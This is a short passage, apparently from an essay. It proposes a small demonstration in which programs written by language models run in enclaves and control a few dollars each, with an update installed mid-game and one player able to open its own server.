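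A small demonstration wouldn't need new technology. Researchers could take programs written by language models, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, run them in enclaves, and let each control a deposit of a few dollars. They should install an update halfway through and let one of the players open up its own server.
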